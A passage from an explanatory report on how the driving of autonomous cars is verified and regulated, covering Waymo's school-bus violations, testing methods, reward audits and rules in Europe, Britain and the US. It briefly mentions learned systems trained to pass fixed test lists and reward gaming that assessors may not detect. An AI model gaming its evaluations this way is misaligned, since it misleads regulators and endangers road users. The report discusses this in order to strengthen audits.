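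While working on a repair, developers can also restrict where and when the cars drive. After discovering that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to an NHTSA recall letter. When its cars were at risk of entering closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving, according to another NHTSA letter. Such limits reduce the danger before developers find a complete fix, and they are less likely to affect how the cars drive elsewhere.

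Austin's school district had asked for such a limit, but its proposed hours, 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and 3:00 to 7:00 in the evening, would have stopped the service for more than eight hours a day. Koopman suggests less drastic measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using school bus tracking apps to route the cars around buses.

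## Tests that could verify a learned or a rule-based driver

Waymo's school bus violations raise two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the driving standard is right, such as whether staying stopped for a school bus should outrank clearing the way for another vehicle. The second is whether the car meets that standard on the road. The January 12 violation in Austin raised the second question, because Waymo said it had already corrected the priority, but a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were off.

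People can read written rules before the car drives, which makes the standard easier to check, but the rules don't ensure that the car meets it. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) tested two versions of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, against 24 provisions of Chinese traffic law in simulation. The older version, whose decisions came entirely from hand-written code, broke 12 of them, and the newer one, which used deep learning, broke 14.

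Six kinds of check can help verify a driver. It makes sense to check the rules first, because an error in them makes every later test measure the wrong thing.

| Check | What it needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Review of written rules | The rules, thresholds, exceptions and priorities | Whether the rules conflict, leave gaps or misstate the law |
| Formal proof | A mathematical model of the car and its surroundings | That the modelled car never breaks a rule, under stated assumptions |
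| Runtime monitor applied to logs | Rules written as formulas, and records of driving | Whether the recorded driving obeyed the formulas |
| Falsification in simulation | A simulator and the driving software | That the software can break a rule, with an example |
| Track test | The real car and staged situations | What the car does in those situations |
| Road statistics | Counts of violations and of chances to commit them | An upper limit on how often the software fails |

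### Reading the rules

A reviewer compares each formula with its legal source. In the translation that Sun and colleagues use, Chinese law says that vehicles turning right *can* pass a red light if they don't hinder anyone. Their formula requires a car in that position to be moving within two time steps, which turns a permission into a duty. They treat green lights the same way, and some of the violations they found were cars that didn't move on green. A lawyer could find this mistake by reading the formula, and an engineer could fix it with a one-line change.

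These tests don't cover every traffic law, so a car that passes them may still break the laws they leave out. Sun and colleagues reviewed 60 provisions and could write 57 as formulas. The other three, including a duty to obey ferry staff, were too vague. They could test only 24, mainly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway tracks and arrow-shaped traffic lights. They could not test any of the 12 highway provisions. *ROMAN* (2026), which describes a later test of Apollo, also covers only laws that STL can express.

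Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, suggest a more systematic way to look for gaps. They labelled 5,897 Chinese traffic scenarios with tags for features such as T-junctions and work zones, and found only 896 distinct combinations of tags. A reviewer could check which rules apply to each combination. If none does, the rulebook may have a gap, and if two rules require incompatible actions, it has a conflict. The list would miss any situation absent from the recordings.

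Jian and colleagues used a language model to match 310 legal provisions to the tags. On provisions outside its training data, the model found about 95% of the tags that applied, but roughly a quarter of the tags it proposed were wrong, so people would still need to check its output.

### What a proof covers

A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, which no number of tests can do. For example, the proof for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) covers endless sequences of braking and accelerating, as long as the cars stay within the assumed limits.

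The assumptions behind a test can decide its result. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a large library of test scenarios can't cover every way traffic might develop from a given scene. Its program projects the scene forward for each choice open to the car and checks a rule on each branch. In one example, a car travelling at 5 m/s must enter the left or right lane and stay at least two seconds from a collision. Each lane has a vehicle 5.5 metres ahead. The vehicle on the right is moving at 2 m/s, so the gap closes in 1.8 seconds and that choice fails. The vehicle on the left is moving at 5 m/s, so the gap never closes and that choice passes.

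But the program assumes that other vehicles keep their current acceleration. If the vehicle on the left braked at 8 m/s², it would stop within 1.6 metres, and the car would hit it after 1.4 seconds unless the car braked too. Both choices would then fail. Labzhaniia and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only if the assumed forecast is correct.

Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, simplify the road much more. They divide a highway into a grid on which vehicles move from cell to cell, so a program can search through the possible sequences of moves. The search can reveal forbidden overtaking, but it can't confirm a stopping distance, because the grid leaves out exact positions. They recommend the method for offline work such as generating test cases.

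Proofs about networks are harder. Manas and colleagues describe a method for estimating whether small changes to the input could change the conclusion of a system that combines a network with logical rules. Computing the exact answer is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the systems grow, so their method computes approximate bounds. Even a perfect result would show only that slight noise doesn't change how the system classifies a particular stop sign, not that the system recognises every stop sign. For a learned driver, it is usually more practical to prove properties of a hand-written check that can reject the network's trajectories.

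### Checking the logs

A runtime monitor needs only a record of what happened. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a car must start moving within 10 seconds of a light turning green if nobody with priority is in the way. The monitor starts a countdown when these conditions hold, resets if the car moves in time, and records a violation if the countdown runs out.

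This calculation doesn't depend on how the car made its decision, so the same monitor works for a hand-written planner, an end-to-end model or a human driver. A regulator could use it on several companies' logs without inspecting any network.

Wang and colleagues also use monitors to predict violations. They recorded 30 runs of each scenario, estimated how likely each kind of situation was to lead to another, and had the monitor raise an alarm when the car's chance of staying within the rule fell too low. The alarm came before the violation in all seven scenarios they report. At the setting that produced no false alarms, it came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation, so at least one warning was too late to be useful. They acknowledge that 30 runs are far too few to certify the predictions.

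A monitor's main weakness is that it depends on the accuracy of the record. Wang and colleagues' monitor uses Apollo's own perception data, so if Apollo fails to detect a pedestrian, the monitor doesn't check whether the car gave way. A monitor that relied on the remote assistant's answer on January 12 would also find nothing wrong.

Auditors therefore need evidence from outside the car. Suppose a school district's cameras recorded 200 encounters between its stopped buses and a company's cars, while the company's logs listed only 190. The auditors should look at the ten missing encounters first, because the cars may not have recognised those buses.

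A monitor can handle small measurement errors by reporting inconclusive cases separately instead of marking each one as a pass or a fail. For example, if a car must leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres and its sensors are accurate to within 20 centimetres, any recorded gap between 1.3 and 1.7 metres is inconclusive.

### Searching for failures

Falsification means actively searching for a failure. LawBreaker first identifies the different ways to break each law. At a yellow light, for example, a car can fail to stop when it has room, or fail to continue when it is already on the line. LawBreaker then runs 20 random scenes in a simulator and uses robustness to measure how close the car came to each kind of violation. It combines and alters the most promising scenes, changing the positions and speeds of other vehicles, the weather and the time of day, and repeats the process for 20 generations.

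By this count, there were 82 ways to break the laws that Sun and colleagues tested. In six comparisons, LawBreaker's scenes revealed on average one to five more of these ways than the same number of random scenes. Altogether, LawBreaker produced 173 scenes in which the car broke a law and had an accident, 77 with the older version of Apollo and 96 with the newer one. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer version's deep learning model, which drove more aggressively. They may be right, but comparing two versions of one system provides weak evidence about learned driving in general.

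Sun and colleagues gave Apollo the exact positions of nearby objects, so these were decision-making failures, and the tests would have missed any perception failures. Delays between the simulator and the driving software may have caused some of the violations, although the researchers reproduced each problem at least three times.

A search that finds no violations is only weak evidence that a driver obeys the law. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) compares seven search programs on a later version of Apollo, with ten laws and three hours of computing time for each program. LawBreaker found violations of two laws, so a company that had used only LawBreaker could have reported no violations of the other eight. VioHawk found violations of nine laws, and the new program, SLaFE, found violations of all ten.

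SLaFE does better partly because it removes the car's legal options. It estimates how much of the road the car can reach would put it in violation, then adds or moves other vehicles to increase that share. Seven of the ten laws were American, and Apollo may never have been designed to follow them. Even so, the comparison suggests that a company whose search finds no faults should also show that the search can find them. It could, for instance, plant 50 known faults in a copy of the software and report how many the search detects.

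Chang and colleagues searched for violations of the 19 rules in ScenicRules. They used 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California, with 30 variations of each. For half of the common scenarios, they chose 100 of 3,232 possible arrangements of two other vehicles and a pedestrian. Each remaining arrangement differed from at least one of the chosen 100 in at most two of seven attributes, such as a vehicle's position or manoeuvre.

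The tests covered a simple rule-based planner and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The severity score in the table runs from 0 (no violations) to 1 (every rule broken) and gives more weight to higher-priority rules.

| Scenarios | Runs with a violation, rule-based | Runs with a violation, trained | Average severity, rule-based | Average severity, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, without pedestrians | 76.6% | 96.9% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
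| Common, with a pedestrian | 86.4% | 97.7% | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Near-accident, without pedestrians or cyclists | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The trained policy broke rules more often in common scenes. In near-accidents, the rule-based planner broke them slightly more often, and its violations were about twice as severe. These figures are not crash rates, because a run counts as a violation if the car breaks any rule, and the search was designed to find violations.

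The results are also weak evidence about commercial systems. The experiment is better evidence for the search method than for either kind of driver, since neither driver was built to obey these 19 rules. The rule-based planner follows a path that it receives in advance, and the trained policy comes with the simulator. Waymo's system, by contrast, draws on driving data from a large fleet and has a separate layer that can reject a trajectory.

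Varying a scene can reveal different failures. In one scenario, a car went straight through a junction while an oncoming vehicle turned left. The two collided in one variation, and in another the car swerved to avoid the collision and left the road.

### On the track

A track test uses the real car, with its brakes, tyres and delays. Jian and colleagues ran a similar test at a Chinese national competition for automated driving, where 20 systems from research institutions drove through 15 scenarios on real roads with virtual traffic. A monitor in each car's trunk compared the trajectories of the car and the virtual vehicles with the legal requirements.

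Seventeen of the 20 systems made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, such as crossing double solid yellow lines. More than half failed to give way when required, such as to an emergency vehicle or a pedestrian at a marked crossing. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings. The organisers had designed the scenarios to provoke violations, so these figures don't measure performance in ordinary driving. Research systems may also be much less polished than commercial ones.

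Virtual traffic makes dangerous tests safe, but a real camera can't see a virtual pedestrian, so a test of how cars behave around school buses would need a real bus. Testing every combination of seven makes of bus, five directions of approach, three signal states and three lighting conditions would take 315 runs, or a little over 50 hours at ten minutes each. The bus should stay still for several minutes in some runs, because the fault that led to Waymo's recall made cars set off too early. Some runs should use a parked bus with its signals off, to catch a car that has learned to stop for every bus.

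### Counting encounters

Only driving on public roads includes everything that designers of tests fail to think of. Suppose a company's cars meet 300 stopped school buses and pass none of them illegally. If the true violation rate were 1% and the encounters were independent, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This makes 1% the 95% upper bound, since any higher rate would produce at least one violation more than 95% of the time. With no violations in *n* encounters, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 encounters. Each violation raises the number needed:

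| Violations observed | Encounters needed for a bound of 1% | Encounters needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

Even a 0.1% violation rate may be too high. At that rate, a fleet that met 10,000 stopped buses a month could still commit ten violations.

Encounters are also rarely independent. If all 300 took place at the same ten bus stops, and the car always behaved the same way at each stop, the company would have only ten independent observations, and the upper bound would be about 26%.

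Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. Without the number of encounters, we can't tell how reassuring this is. The upper bound on the citation rate per encounter would be 1% after 300 encounters and 0.01% after 30,000. Encounters also drop when schools close for the summer, and police can issue a citation only if someone sees or records the violation.

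### When the software changes

Road statistics apply to the software version that did the driving. Suppose one version has 3,000 encounters with buses without a failure, and its replacement has 300. The combined data put an upper bound of 0.09% on the failure rate, while the new version's data alone put it at 1%. Combining them is justified only if the update didn't change how the car behaves around buses, which can be hard to know, as Waymo found after its August 2025 change to prediction.

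Frequent updates can make the target unreachable. If a fleet meets 500 stopped buses a month and gets new software every month, no version will meet enough buses to establish a bound below 0.6% on its failure rate before it is replaced.

Verifying a repair has the same problem. To judge whether Waymo's update fixed the recalled fault, investigators need separate counts of incidents and encounters after the update, and they need to work out which of those incidents the same fault caused.

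Other evidence remains more useful after a software update. A review of the rules is valid until the rules change, and a proof is valid while its assumptions hold. Engineers can repeat a simulated search overnight. They can also run the new software on sensor data from recorded encounters and check whether it would still have waited. If it would have waited in all 3,000, much of the earlier evidence still applies. But if the new software moves off at a different moment, the recording can't show what the car would have seen next.

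### An audit of a learned reward

Monitors and road tests show how a car drives, but not whether a reward learned from human judgements is a good standard. Such a reward has no list of rules to review, so auditors should start with the raters' instructions. Even without seeing the ratings, a regulator might object that an illegal act counts as no worse than two minor faults in Waymo's rubric.

The next step is to measure how much people agree. Several people should judge each pair of trajectories independently, instead of one researcher as in the DriveCritic test set. The auditors should report the results separately for groups such as riders, pedestrians and traffic police. If people split evenly on whether to pass a stopped truck, the data can't settle the question, and someone has to decide and defend the choice.

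The auditors should then compare the reward's choices with people's on new pairs of trajectories. They should select these pairs at random and withhold them from the developer, who could otherwise train on them. If the reward matches people's choices on 85% of 400 pairs, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. If the evaluator takes both trajectories as input together, the auditors should also swap their order, since swapping alone changed DriveCritic's answer in 18% of pairs.

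An average can hide the most important mistakes. If legality conflicts with progress in only 5% of pairs, a reward that gets all of those wrong and 90% of the others right still scores 85.5% overall. The audit therefore needs a separate set of pairs in which the legal trajectory is slower. It should also include sanity checks, such as whether a crash scores below staying parked.

These pairs can show how much time a violation must save before the reward favors it. The auditors keep the scene fixed and increase the delay that the illegal trajectory avoids, from ten seconds to a minute to half an hour. With the invented reward for the stopped truck, the preference switches once crossing the line saves more than 61 seconds. People can then discuss whether saving a minute justifies crossing a solid line. No ordinary delay should justify passing a school bus with its stop arm out. The auditors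 should also change the solid line to a dashed one. If the scores stay the same, the reward probably doesn't depend on the marking.

The auditors would need access to the reward but would not need to understand the network that computes it. Direct preference optimization produces no separate reward, but the auditors could ask the developer how much preference training raised or lowered each trajectory's probability.

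Training on a good reward can still produce a bad driver, because the policy may not learn to follow the reward in every situation. A developer that passed this audit would still need the monitors, searches, track tests and road statistics to show how the car drives.

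## What regulators require of automated driving

The law in the main markets lets developers write a car's driving standard as rules or learn it from people. It specifies how the car must behave, how the company must show that the car is safe, or both. In Europe, Britain and Japan, an authority must approve a vehicle model before it goes on sale, a process called type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator can act later if it finds a defect.

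### The UN's safety case

A UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems on June 24, 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals. The other is a global technical regulation that countries with different systems, such as the United States and China, can build into their own law. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), so as of December 2026 they do not yet bind anyone.

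Both texts require the manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a safety case as consisting of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. For example, a company might claim that its car stays stopped for school buses. It would argue that the software recognises the bus's signals and ranks waiting above every competing goal, and its evidence would be track tests, simulated searches and counts of real encounters. A type-approval authority or another designated assessor then reviews the case.

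The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding faults, approving updates and learning from incidents. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor and report on its driving. In session reports that appear in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the UN texts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. The UN rules require certain behaviour, such as obeying traffic law and avoiding collisions, but they mainly set out the process a manufacturer must follow.

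This approach suits learned drivers, because a developer can train a network to pass any fixed list of tests. But like a rulebook, it can have gaps. The company chooses the claims, and an assessor reading a well-supported argument may not notice that one is missing. Two assessors could also accept quite different evidence for the same claim. A guidance document should narrow those differences, but the forum's experts were still refining it for a September 2026 session (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

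Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China helped draft the global regulation and that its own mandatory national standard will set more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) adds that China had finished drafting the standard by late June and was putting it through approval, and that it will include standardised test scenarios. The standard would come closer than the UN rules to prescribing how vehicles behave.

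### Numbers in European law

The older UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping, where the car drives itself on a motorway and a person must be ready to take over. Its guidance on emergencies includes a formula meant to capture human care, in which a model driver starts to brake 0.75 seconds after recognising a danger.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies the same approach to driverless vehicles. It covers passenger and goods services in a set area or on a set route, and automated parking. One of its formulas determines when a car must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in. Let *v* be the speed at which the car is closing on that vehicle. The car must avoid the collision if the time left before impact is more than

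*v*/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here β is the car's braking rate, ρ is the time it takes to start braking, and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full strength. For a car whose passengers are seated and belted, the regulation sets these at 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds. If the car took 0.75 seconds to start braking, like the model driver in Regulation 157, the threshold would be 2.29 seconds. Between 1.64 and 2.29 seconds, European law therefore requires the car to avoid crashes that such a driver could not.

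Other provisions are similarly specific. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a visible pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h or less. If something hides the pedestrian until late, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. When it turns across oncoming traffic, it must allow for an oncoming driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². At 14 m/s, that driver would need about 54 metres to stop, which is the distance covered in 3.8 seconds at that speed.

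These are the kind of values that Mobileye wanted regulators to choose for responsibility-sensitive safety, though they cover only a few situations. They are also defaults, so a manufacturer may use different values if it documents its assumptions, shows that the car is free of unreasonable risk and supports this with data from cars in service.

When a car can't avoid risking someone's life, the regulation also forbids it to weigh people by personal characteristics or to put its passengers' lives above those of people outside the vehicle. An engineer can still make the car slow down near children, because under the regulation the car should take vulnerability into account. But a reward that gave passengers' lives extra weight would be illegal. An inspector could find such a weight in a rulebook by reading it, but would have to test a learned reward to find it.

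For everything else, the manufacturer must show that the vehicle is no riskier than a comparable one with a human driver. One possible criterion in the regulation is one death per ten million hours of operation. That is a hundred times less strict than Mobileye's target, but still hard to show by driving. By the rule of 3/*n*, demonstrating it would take 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 mph. A fleet of 1,500 cars driving ten hours a day would need about five and a half years. Approval therefore has to rest on other evidence. The regulation combines a review of the safety concept, an audit of the company and physical tests. The authority chooses the test parameters, such as speeds and positions, and may not rely on simulation alone.

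Under an EU scheme for small series, no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type can be registered each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible for automated parking at up to 30 km/h. It lets the approval authority set the pass and fail criteria for parking tests.

### "Safely and legally" in Britain

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a self-driving vehicle as one that can travel "safely and legally" without anyone monitoring it. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Secretary of State, the minister responsible, decides whether a vehicle meets this test in a given place and set of circumstances.

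The Act's definition of "legally" accepts that any fleet will sometimes break a rule, which is more realistic than demanding perfect obedience. A later section is stricter, and lets the minister change, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation after a single infraction. The minister doesn't have to, and a sensible one would presumably treat touching a white line differently from running a red light. But the Act doesn't set out which infractions matter most, so developers have no official order of priority to copy into a rulebook.

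None of this applies yet, because the minister can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026), and the consultation closed on September 9. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, says the final statement should go before Parliament in 2027.

The draft has ten principles, including obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. The tenth bears directly on learning from people because it covers the use of human driving data to judge whether a vehicle is safe. The data should come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. In the hypothetical example where nine in ten drivers roll through a stop sign, only the driver who stops would fit that description.

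Applied to training data, this principle would stop a car from learning common bad habits. But its wording is about assessment, so it may not cover the recordings that a developer trains on. Applying it to them would also make learning from people depend on written rules, because someone has to decide which drivers obeyed the law. The formulas that Maierhofer and colleagues tested on German motorways would exclude 63% of the recorded vehicles, many of them for following distances that a police officer might ignore.

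### Can anyone write down careful driving?

British law and the UN rules both use the careful and competent human driver as their benchmark. This driver is better than average, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The phrase is otherwise vague, and members of the public who discussed it in six government workshops often found it ambiguous. They explained it by describing behaviour rather than crash rates.

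In *Automated vehicles*, the government rejected a suggestion from some respondents that automated vehicles be required to have a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. A numerical requirement would be clearer, but the government reasoned that small trials could not produce enough data and that collision statistics arrive too late to help with a decision before launch. Both reasons are sound, given how many miles of driving such comparisons take.

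The British government prefers to test behaviour. Britain's driving-test agency and its vehicle certification agency have adapted driving examiners' framework and applied it to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more specific benchmark for lane-keeping systems, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft UN guidance that allows manufacturers to compare a car with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or combine methods, with no presumption that any option is better.

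Regulation 157 and the European thresholds express part of the benchmark as formulas, which cover emergencies where the outcome depends mostly on reaction time and braking. Formulas cannot fully capture the British draft's requirement to be "considerate around pedestrians". A minimum gap and a maximum speed would cover some of it, but a car could meet both limits and still creep towards an elderly person on a crossing in a way that any examiner would mark down.

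Human judges have limits too. In the Reasonable Crowd dataset, a single annotator sometimes differed from the majority. Trained examiners may well agree more closely, but regulators should measure this by having several examiners judge the same drives. An examiner also sees very little driving. If a situation comes up once in 10,000 miles, a 20-mile test has about a 0.2% chance of including it.

A person who drives well for 40 minutes and knows the law will probably stop for an unfamiliar type of school bus, but a network's good driving in ordinary traffic is weaker evidence that it will stop. *Automated vehicles* cites Waymo research that found the company's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles, yet Waymo's cars later drove past stopped school buses. The benchmark therefore needs formulas for emergencies, examiners for ordinary driving, and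 targeted tests for rare situations that neither is likely to cover.

### American recalls and California's notices

Federal safety standards in the United States cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but do not define good driving. Companies that test or run automated vehicles must report certain crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate and press for a recall if it suspects a safety defect. The states set traffic law. Federal law therefore does not prescribe how a driverless car must drive, or what method developers must use to produce that driving, before the car goes into service.

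The recall power still covers driving behaviour, as Waymo's school bus recall showed. But the crash-reporting order does not cover traffic violations that don't cause a crash. A similar order for serious violations would help, although a car's software can't log an illegal pass of a school bus it didn't recognise.

The UN's global regulation could change the federal approach. A country that votes for such a regulation must begin its own process of considering it, but does not have to adopt it. The American representative said in January that the United States intended to publish the draft for public comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis for American readers by the law firm Sidley, stresses that the draft sets no single performance figure.

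California has dealt with a more basic problem, which is that a driverless car has no driver to ticket. Since July 1, 2026, under Assembly Bill 1777, police have been able to give the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can restrict or suspend its permit. Notices suit software better than fines do, because the DMV can look for the same fault across a fleet. Like citations, though, they undercount violations.

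### When crossing the line is lawful

None of these regimes has a general exception for breaches that seem justified. Whether a car may cross a solid line to pass a stopped truck depends mainly on the local traffic code. Britain has an exception for passing stationary vehicles, so a car that does this properly commits no infraction. In California, the company could receive a notice if its car made the same manoeuvre across double yellow lines.

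The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires an automated car to obey the traffic rules of the country where it drives. It also requires tests to confirm that the car does not disrupt traffic, for example by stopping in its lane too often. These requirements can conflict, such as when the car could pass a truck only by crossing a solid line, and the regulation doesn't rank them. It is more flexible in dangerous situations. Its examples of suitable responses to an oncoming vehicle that strays into the car's path include moving out of the lane.

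The regulation also specifies little about how an inspector would find out that a car had crossed a solid line. The car must record the start and end of an "intentional lane crossing", but has to keep this record only if an event such as a collision, emergency braking or an aborted lane change follows within 30 seconds. A car could therefore cross solid lines every day without incident and leave no trace in the required records.

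Regulators have acknowledged that driver assistance systems may not be able to obey every traffic rule. In a text on these systems published by EUR-Lex, they recognise that traffic rules are complex and vary between countries, and they rely on the human driver to make up for this, which is not an option for driverless cars.

When a human driver breaks a traffic rule, an officer can decide not to write a ticket, or a court can accept an excuse. A developer has to decide beforehand when thousands of cars may break the rule, and a written instruction such as "cross after 60 seconds" looks like a plan to break the law. This gives companies a reason to leave the decision to a learned model, where nobody can point to a sentence that permits the breach. Regulators could remove that incentive by adding exceptions like Britain's to the traffic code. They could also require companies to declare which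 breaches their cars will commit on purpose, and then test whether the cars commit any others.

### Traffic law as data

A car also needs data on which rules apply where it is driving. Britain's 2024 Act allows ministers to require traffic authorities to supply their local orders, such as speed limits and road closures, in a standard digital form. An international standards project, METR (Management of Electronic Traffic Regulations), has a similar aim. With such data, a car could apply a 20 mph limit outside a school from 8 to 9 in the morning, even if a parked van hides the sign.

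A digital record would help with missing signs and outdated maps, but it doesn't settle what a rule means. It can show that a line is solid, but not when crossing it is "necessary". Researchers and companies still translate such terms into formulas themselves, so two cars can apply different versions of the same law. The European thresholds for turning come closest to an official translation, since they apply where there are no more specific traffic rules. If a government published its own formulas for a few clauses, such as the safe following distance, companies could build to them and courts could compare them with the original text. However, a mistake in an official formula would end up in every car.

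### What an inspector can demand

To check the driving standard itself, an inspector would ask for a rule-based planner's rules, their parameters and priorities, and any proofs. For a learned planner, the inspector would ask for the training recordings, the labels, the instructions to raters, the reward and a record of each training run.

| Regime | Rule-based system | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
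| EU | Control strategies, and how each input affects the driving | The same, plus how the company processes data if the system learns continuously |
| Britain, once the powers are in force | Any relevant document, including rules, parameters and proofs | Any relevant document, including recordings, labels and training records |
| United States, federal | Information relevant to a suspected defect | The same |

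The European documentation rules fit hand-written software better than learned models. The manufacturer must list every input and describe how it affects the car's behaviour. That is easy for a formula in which the following distance depends on speed. For an end-to-end model that takes in millions of pixels, a company can name the cameras but can't say what each pixel does. Their reference to continuous learning probably doesn't apply to most current systems, because developers usually train a network and then install a fixed version.

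The regulation requires detailed records of the data used to validate a simulator, but has no matching requirement for the recordings used to train the car to drive. An inspector could still argue that the manufacturer should provide them, because it must show how it arrived at the system's decision-making logic, and in a trained network that logic comes from the data. The authority can also withhold approval until the evidence satisfies it, which may be more effective than a specific right to see the recordings.

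The car's own records are more useful. They must include requests to a remote operator, the operator's inputs, and the software version at the time. Under such a rule, a Waymo car in Austin would have recorded the wrong answer its remote assistant gave on January 12.

Britain's powers will be much broader. The minister will be able to demand information in a new form, so an inspector could ask for a list of every training scene with a stopped bus, even if the company has never compiled such a list. The minister can also require a company to send its engineers to answer questions, and can get a warrant to search premises and operate computers there. Withholding or falsifying safety information can lead to up to five years in prison, or up to 14 if the offence conceals an increased risk that then leads to a death or serious injury. The warrants cover premises that a regulated company uses,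 so they may not cover those of a separate supplier that trained the network.

In the United States, NHTSA can already request extensive information once it suspects a defect, although it did not specifically ask Waymo for training examples. Inspectors have to know what to ask for, and that expertise may be scarcer than the legal power to ask. European assessors must be competent in two safety standards, ISO 26262 for hazards caused by faults and ISO/PAS 21448 for hazards that arise without a fault, such as a camera system missing a pedestrian. They must also understand how cybersecurity affects them. But the regulation does not require assessors to know how to examine a training set, recognise reward gaming or check the assumptions of a formal proof.

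Britain's draft principles also leave out explainability, which the government plans to cover elsewhere in its rules. Until then, an inspector with access to a learned reward can still test it by varying the scene, without an explanation of the network. None of the European or British provisions specifically requires a company to give inspectors a copy of the reward that they can run.
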